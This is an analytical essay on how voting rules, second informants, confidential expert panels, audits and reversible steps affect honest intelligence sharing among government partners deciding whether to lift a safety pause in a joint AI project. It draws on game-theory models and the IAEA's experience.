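Whether a warning lifts the safety check in a joint AI project can depend on how many partners have to accept it. Suppose three partners vote on a sender's alarm. The boldest would accelerate if the rival's closeness to a breakout were above 0.4, the middle one above 0.5 and the most cautious above 0.6. The sender wants to accelerate whenever closeness is above 0.1, so it raises the alarm in all those cases. Partners who hear the alarm therefore expect closeness to be 0.55, the midpoint between 0.1 and 1. That persuades all but the most cautious partner, so the alarm succeeds under majority rule but fails under unanimity.

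### What each voting rule gets wrong

| Rival's closeness | Partners who would lift the check if they knew | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | None | Keeps the check | Keeps the check |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | None | Lifts it, against all three | Keeps it |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | One | Lifts it, against two | Keeps it |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Two | Lifts it | Keeps it |
| 0.6 to 1 | All three | Lifts it | Keeps it, against all three |

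In 40% of situations, majority rule lifts a check that most partners would have kept, and in another 40%, unanimity keeps a check that all of them would have lifted. Since the two mistakes are equally common here, the choice of rule depends on whether an unchecked model or a rival's head start would do more damage.

Unanimity also gives the sender a reason to show its evidence. If it could convince its partners that it warns only above 0.2, its alarm would imply a closeness of 0.6, just enough to persuade the most cautious partner, but it can't convince them by its word alone. Under majority rule, it gets the decision it wants without showing any evidence.

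### How a veto can encourage exaggeration

In a real project, several members would each hold some of the evidence and talk before voting. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, study this situation using a jury of three. Each juror has one piece of evidence, which points to guilt or innocence but may be wrong. A cautious juror will convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while a bold juror needs only one piece to do so. Before voting, the jurors announce what their evidence suggests, and nobody can check the announcements.

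Suppose a conviction must be unanimous, and a bold juror's own evidence points to innocence. Her announcement matters only if both other jurors announce guilt and at least one of them is cautious. She would then want a conviction, so she does better by falsely announcing guilt. The lie carries no risk, because if the others' announcements make her favor acquittal, she can still vote for it. A member of a joint AI project with a veto over lifting the check is in the same position. It can exaggerate its evidence of a breakout and still block acceleration if the others' evidence is reassuring.

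Under majority rule she can't block a conviction alone, so lying is risky. If both other jurors are bold and hold evidence of innocence, her lie makes them convict someone all three would have acquitted. Suppose each piece of evidence is right 80% of the time, and each of the other jurors is equally likely to be cautious or bold. Her lie then gets her the verdict she wants in 4% of cases and backfires in 13%, so she tells the truth.

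This depends on her not knowing how cautious the others are. If she knew they were both cautious, lying could only help her. Members of an AI project would probably know roughly who wants to accelerate, so majority rule might not make them honest either. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that requiring people to declare their biases before a debate makes them less likely to share all their information.

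They also prove a general result. Under unanimity, members will share everything only if they are certain to agree on the decision once they have all the evidence. The proof assumes that the right evidence could change any member's mind and that everyone agrees which decision each piece of evidence supports. Allies may disagree even about that, which would make sharing harder still. The proof doesn't show which rule works better when members share only part of what they know. In *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2002) found that majority rule leads to more sharing and fewer errors in one kind of three-member committee.

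Whether members exaggerate or play down the danger from the rival depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the check stays in place unless everyone votes to lift it, members have a reason to exaggerate the danger. If training resumes unless everyone votes to extend the check, a cautious member can safely play down the danger, because that member can still end the check alone.

Unanimity looks better when members can prove what they know. *Deliberation with Partially Verifiable Information* extends the jury model to members who can, for example, produce a certified document. A cautious member with a veto can then safely show an alarming image, because it can still vote to keep the check. Partners can therefore assume that a withheld image is reassuring, provided they know that every member has one. But politics may undermine this reasoning, because a government that showed its allies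 an alarming image and was then the only one to block them would anger them, and might prefer to withhold the image.

### When the voting rule stops mattering

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) let members talk freely before voting, in public or private and for as many rounds as they want. They find that every rule short of unanimity then allows the same set of outcomes, because the members settle on a decision while they talk and then all vote for it. If all five members of a project vote to lift the check, no single member can change the result by switching their vote, whether the rule requires three votes or four. If the rule requires all five, any member can block the decision, so unanimity allows fewer outcomes.

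The result covers what members could agree on, so two projects with different rules might still reach different decisions. It also requires some members to vote for a decision they dislike, on the grounds that their vote makes no difference. A government that has to explain its vote at home may refuse.

Gerardi and Yariv's result also requires that no member has a veto, so it does not apply to some designs that look like supermajority rules. Under Forethought's two-thirds rule, the United States has enough votes to block any major decision. It could exaggerate a warning and still block acceleration if its partners' evidence reassured it, but the other members would not have that protection.

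Gerardi and Yariv describe a jury experiment by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey in which people tended to reveal their information before voting, but less fully than theory predicted. In an experiment by Blinder and Morgan, groups solved a statistical problem and a monetary policy puzzle, and those that needed unanimity took about as long as those that used majority rule. This is slight evidence against the fear that unanimity is slow, although these groups, unlike the members of a joint AI project, had no governments to consult.

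### Members that can act for themselves

Allies may also be more honest if they have enough resources of their own. In the model from Venkatesh (2018), *On Information Aggregation in International Alliances*, each ally receives an imperfect signal, announces it to the others and then decides how much to contribute. The allies share all their signals if their preferences are close enough, given the limits on what each can contribute, but one extreme hawk or dove can prevent this.

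In an example from Venkatesh (2018), *Communication and Commitment with Constraints in International Alliances*, an informed ally's honesty depends on how much it can contribute. One ally knows the facts and wants a response 0.4 higher than its partner does, a bias large enough to make talk useless in the earlier model with a single sender. Here each ally's contribution also counts half as much towards the other's goal as towards its own. If the informed ally can contribute up to 1.8, it tells the whole truth, because it can make up the difference itself. If its limit is 1, it is honest only when the true value is below 0.2, and above that it gives the same high report every time. If its limit is below 0.8, its reports carry no information.

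These models apply better to money and computing power than to a shared safety check, since no member can lift part of the check for itself. Giving every member the resources to act alone could also let each one train a dangerous AI model alone.

Venkatesh's other finding is more useful for a joint project. Both allies gain on average if the uninformed ally commits in advance to how it will respond to each report and caps that response. They gain most when their interests differ widely or the informed ally's resources are tight. Members of a joint project could agree, before anyone raises an alarm, how many weeks a given standard of evidence would cut from the check, up to a fixed maximum. A member would then gain nothing by exaggerating a report beyond what earns the maximum cut.

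### A second informed member

A second member with the same intelligence helps most if its interests oppose the sender's. Suppose this member wants the check lifted only when closeness is above 0.8. If it supports the alarm, the partners expect closeness to be 0.9, and all three vote to lift the check. If it refuses, they expect 0.45, and only the boldest partner wants to accelerate. The project then makes the same decision under either voting rule and never lifts the check against a majority's wishes. It still keeps the check when closeness is between 0.6 and 0.8, although all three partners would have lifted it.

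A second alarmist that warns whenever closeness is above 0.05 would add nothing, because it would support every alarm the sender raised. The economists Krishna and Morgan proved a more general version of this in 2001. In their model, two experts who know the facts speak in turn. Hearing a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, and always helps if their biases are opposed. With opposed biases, a chance to reply can lead the experts to reveal the whole truth.

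Members with large biases can also be useful if the partners have more than one question. Suppose one member sells cyberdefence and exaggerates the rival's progress in cyberattacks but has no reason to mislead anyone about biology, while another does the reverse. The partners can ask each about the subject on which it has nothing to gain. Battaglini showed in 2002 that this approach can reveal everything even when the biases are large, provided that they differ in direction and both members know the facts. It would not help if both members wanted more acceleration on every subject.

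Consulting a second member can do more harm than good if the two members collude. Suppose the sender offers the cautious member a contract in return for supporting every alarm. A supported alarm then shows only that closeness is above 0.1. Partners who don't know about the deal still expect closeness of 0.9, and they lift the check 90% of the time, even under a unanimity rule. If they think there is a 20% chance of such a deal, they should expect closeness of 0.71 instead. The most cautious partner should reject supported alarms only if it thinks the chance of a deal is above 57%. The project could make deals harder by questioning the two members separately and requiring them to declare any contracts or concessions between them.

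### Working on the intelligence together

A project can also change who handles the evidence. Each arrangement below makes some kind of distortion harder, at a price.

| Arrangement | What it makes harder | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| Joint collection | Inventing evidence or passing on only part of it | Members refuse to hand over control, and share the same blind spots |
| Seconded analysts | Writing more than the evidence supports | Analysts may adopt their hosts' views |
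| Small cleared panel | Exaggerating to partners who cannot see the files | Leaks, delay and pressure on the panel |
| Standing dissenter | Relying on assumptions that nobody tests | Delay and routine objections |
| Later audit with penalties | Deliberate misreporting | Results come late, and penalties may silence honest members |
| Reversible first steps | Using one alarm to win the whole decision | More alarms, and temporary steps that become permanent |

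Collecting intelligence jointly would be the most thorough remedy for misreporting, but states rarely accept it. Carnegie and Carson explain in *Secrets in Global Governance* that governments regard secret intelligence as central to their sovereignty and fear that an international body could turn its powers against them. The few exceptions, such as drones flown for United Nations peacekeepers, are controversial. Members of a joint AI project could more easily collaborate on work that needs no secrets, such as testing released models, buying satellite images and tracing chip sales.

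Members could also agree in advance on what counts as a breakout and which tests would show one. Agreed definitions would leave a member less room to stretch a word such as "imminent", and they reveal no sources. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, covers a similar problem for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models. She would share evaluation standards and definitions of AI incidents by default, but decide case by case whether to share forecasts of future models' abilities. She would normally hold back test results on unreleased models, because companies might stop cooperating if the results leaked.

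Thurnherr also warns against a research "monoculture" and thinks several institutes should examine some results separately. A joint unit that replaced its members' own analysts would bring back the problem of several governments repeating one source's mistake.

Seconded analysts, which the Five Eyes already use, can object before their hosts share a misleading assessment. But they see only the files their hosts give them, and after a few years they may think like their hosts. Short postings would reduce this risk. Choosing analysts from members with different interests would also help, since a cautious member's analyst has more reason than an alarmist member's to challenge a poorly supported warning.

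### A confidential panel

A small panel of cleared experts could read the raw intelligence behind a warning and tell all the members whether it supports the claim. This would help a sender that trusts only a few allies with its sources but needs votes from others. Carnegie and Carson describe the same difficulty at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where the United States might, for example, show raw intelligence to Britain and Australia but also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

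Fear of exposing its sources can stop a government from warning others. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act, but they kept quiet. They had reason to worry about exposure, because after the Cuban missile crisis the director of the CIA had concluded that public disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection.

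Members can share sensitive intelligence without making it public if they give it to an organisation that can keep secrets. The organisation's own specialists test the material against other sources, and it publishes a conclusion without the details. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, find that when the IAEA became better at protecting secrets, governments gave it more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

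This is encouraging evidence for a confidential panel, but other changes may explain part of the result. Carnegie and Carson say that the end of the Cold War made reform possible. Hibbs (2012) writes in *Intel Inside* that the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 also turned the agency towards looking for secret sites. Governments might have shared more after these events even if the agency had not improved its security.

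A panel can help a lot even if it misses some false alarms. In the earlier example, an alarm from a sender that invents one in 30% of the cases where it has no evidence raises the partners' belief in a breakout from 10% to only 22%. Suppose a panel with access to the files would catch four out of five invented alarms. An alarm that passed would then raise belief to 46%, enough to justify lifting the check. The panel would cut the expected loss per alarm from about 1.55 to 0.83, so partners should wait for its answer if the delay would add less than about 0.7 to that loss.

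Leaks seem rarer than sceptics might expect. Officials told Carnegie and Carson that the organisations the two had studied generally protected secrets well, although one assumed that a few states could break into his organisation's systems. The government that supplies the intelligence may also leak it. In 2012 the Associated Press published an Iranian document with calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield. Officials of a country critical of Iran's programme had supplied it. Hibbs thinks the IAEA had probably already seen the document and was still debating whether it was genuine. A member that disliked a panel's doubts about its intelligence could also go to the press.

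The panel's findings could also do harm if they became public. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing a violation can weaken international rules by making other states feel more threatened. News that a rival was close to a breakout might similarly lead states outside the project to start racing.

Members also have to believe that the panel is independent. Russia complained that the IAEA's inspections had become "intelligence-driven", and Iran accused Western countries of using the agency to get into other states' security affairs. The agency's best defence was that it did not accept all the intelligence it received. In 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, rejected intelligence that Iraq had restarted secret nuclear work. When his successor, Yukiya Amano, later accepted intelligence about Iran, his acceptance was stronger evidence for other governments because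 the agency had shown it would reject intelligence, a record that a new AI panel would lack.

Even with secrecy, members can choose what to submit. Carnegie and Carson expect governments to hand over evidence about rivals more readily than evidence about themselves or their friends. In a joint AI project, a member that wants to keep the check has no reason to give the panel an alarming intercept, and the panel can't ask for a document it has never heard of. The project could require every member to answer the same questions on fixed dates, including whether it holds any unreported evidence of a breakout. A member hiding evidence would then have to lie to the panel, and a later audit could expose the lie.

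### What nuclear inspectors could check

The IAEA could often check allegations on site. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, explains that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret work, while international inspectors can visit a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. Inspectors also have a legal right to some of this access, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards (Carnegie Moscow Center, *Uncovering the Undeclared*, 2017).

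No treaty gives a joint AI project the right to enter a rival's laboratory. Even with access, its assessors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can weigh uranium, seal containers and measure what has gone missing. A laboratory can copy a model to another building or delete it before a visit, and inspecting the computers that trained it wouldn't reveal what it can do. The assessors would need the model itself and reliable records of its training, and the rival could withhold both.

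An AI panel could usually establish whether a member's report matched its files, but not whether those files accurately described the work in the rival's laboratory. Nuclear inspectors can be misled too, as they were in Iraq before 1991.

### Dissent, audits and reversible steps

A standing dissenter, whose job is to argue against each assessment, can force analysts to test an assumption they have stopped noticing. But if she objects to every alarm, her objection is no evidence of whether a particular alarm is true, so partners learn more when she withdraws it. Suppose she withdraws her objection to 60% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. Her withdrawal is then three times as likely if the alarm is true, which would raise a 22% chance of a breakout to 46%. She should also challenge reassuring assessments, or she will become one more person arguing to keep the check.

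Later audits should judge whether a report matched the evidence its sender held at the time. A penalty for every false alarm would also punish honest mistakes. In the earlier example, 36% of an entirely honest sender's alarms are false. If each false alarm brought a penalty of 20, that sender would expect to lose 7.2 on each warning and might stay silent. If the penalty applied only to reports that the sender's records didn't support, an honest sender that kept careful records would lose nothing.

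Withheld reports are harder to audit than shared ones, because auditors would have to search a member's archives for them, and few governments would allow that. Penalties also do little to deter a government that thinks a breakout would settle the balance of power for good.

Members can take reversible first steps without finding out who is honest. They could immediately reserve chips, prepare staff or run more safety tests while keeping the check in place. Suppose these preparations cause a loss of 0.5 if the alarm is false and reduce the loss from a real breakout from 7 to 3.5. With the earlier loss of 3 from lifting the check on a false alarm, preparing is the best choice when the chance of a breakout is between about 13% and 42%. Partners that put the chance at 22% and 39% would have disagreed about lifting the check, but they should now agree to prepare.

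Making a response easier to obtain also makes it more tempting to raise an alarm. A member that could never have persuaded its partners to lift the check might easily persuade them to make a few preparations, then use the next alarm to ask for more. Each step may be difficult to undo once money has been spent and staff hired. The project could limit this escalation by setting an expiry date for every step and requiring new evidence, rather than a repeat of the first warning, to renew it.
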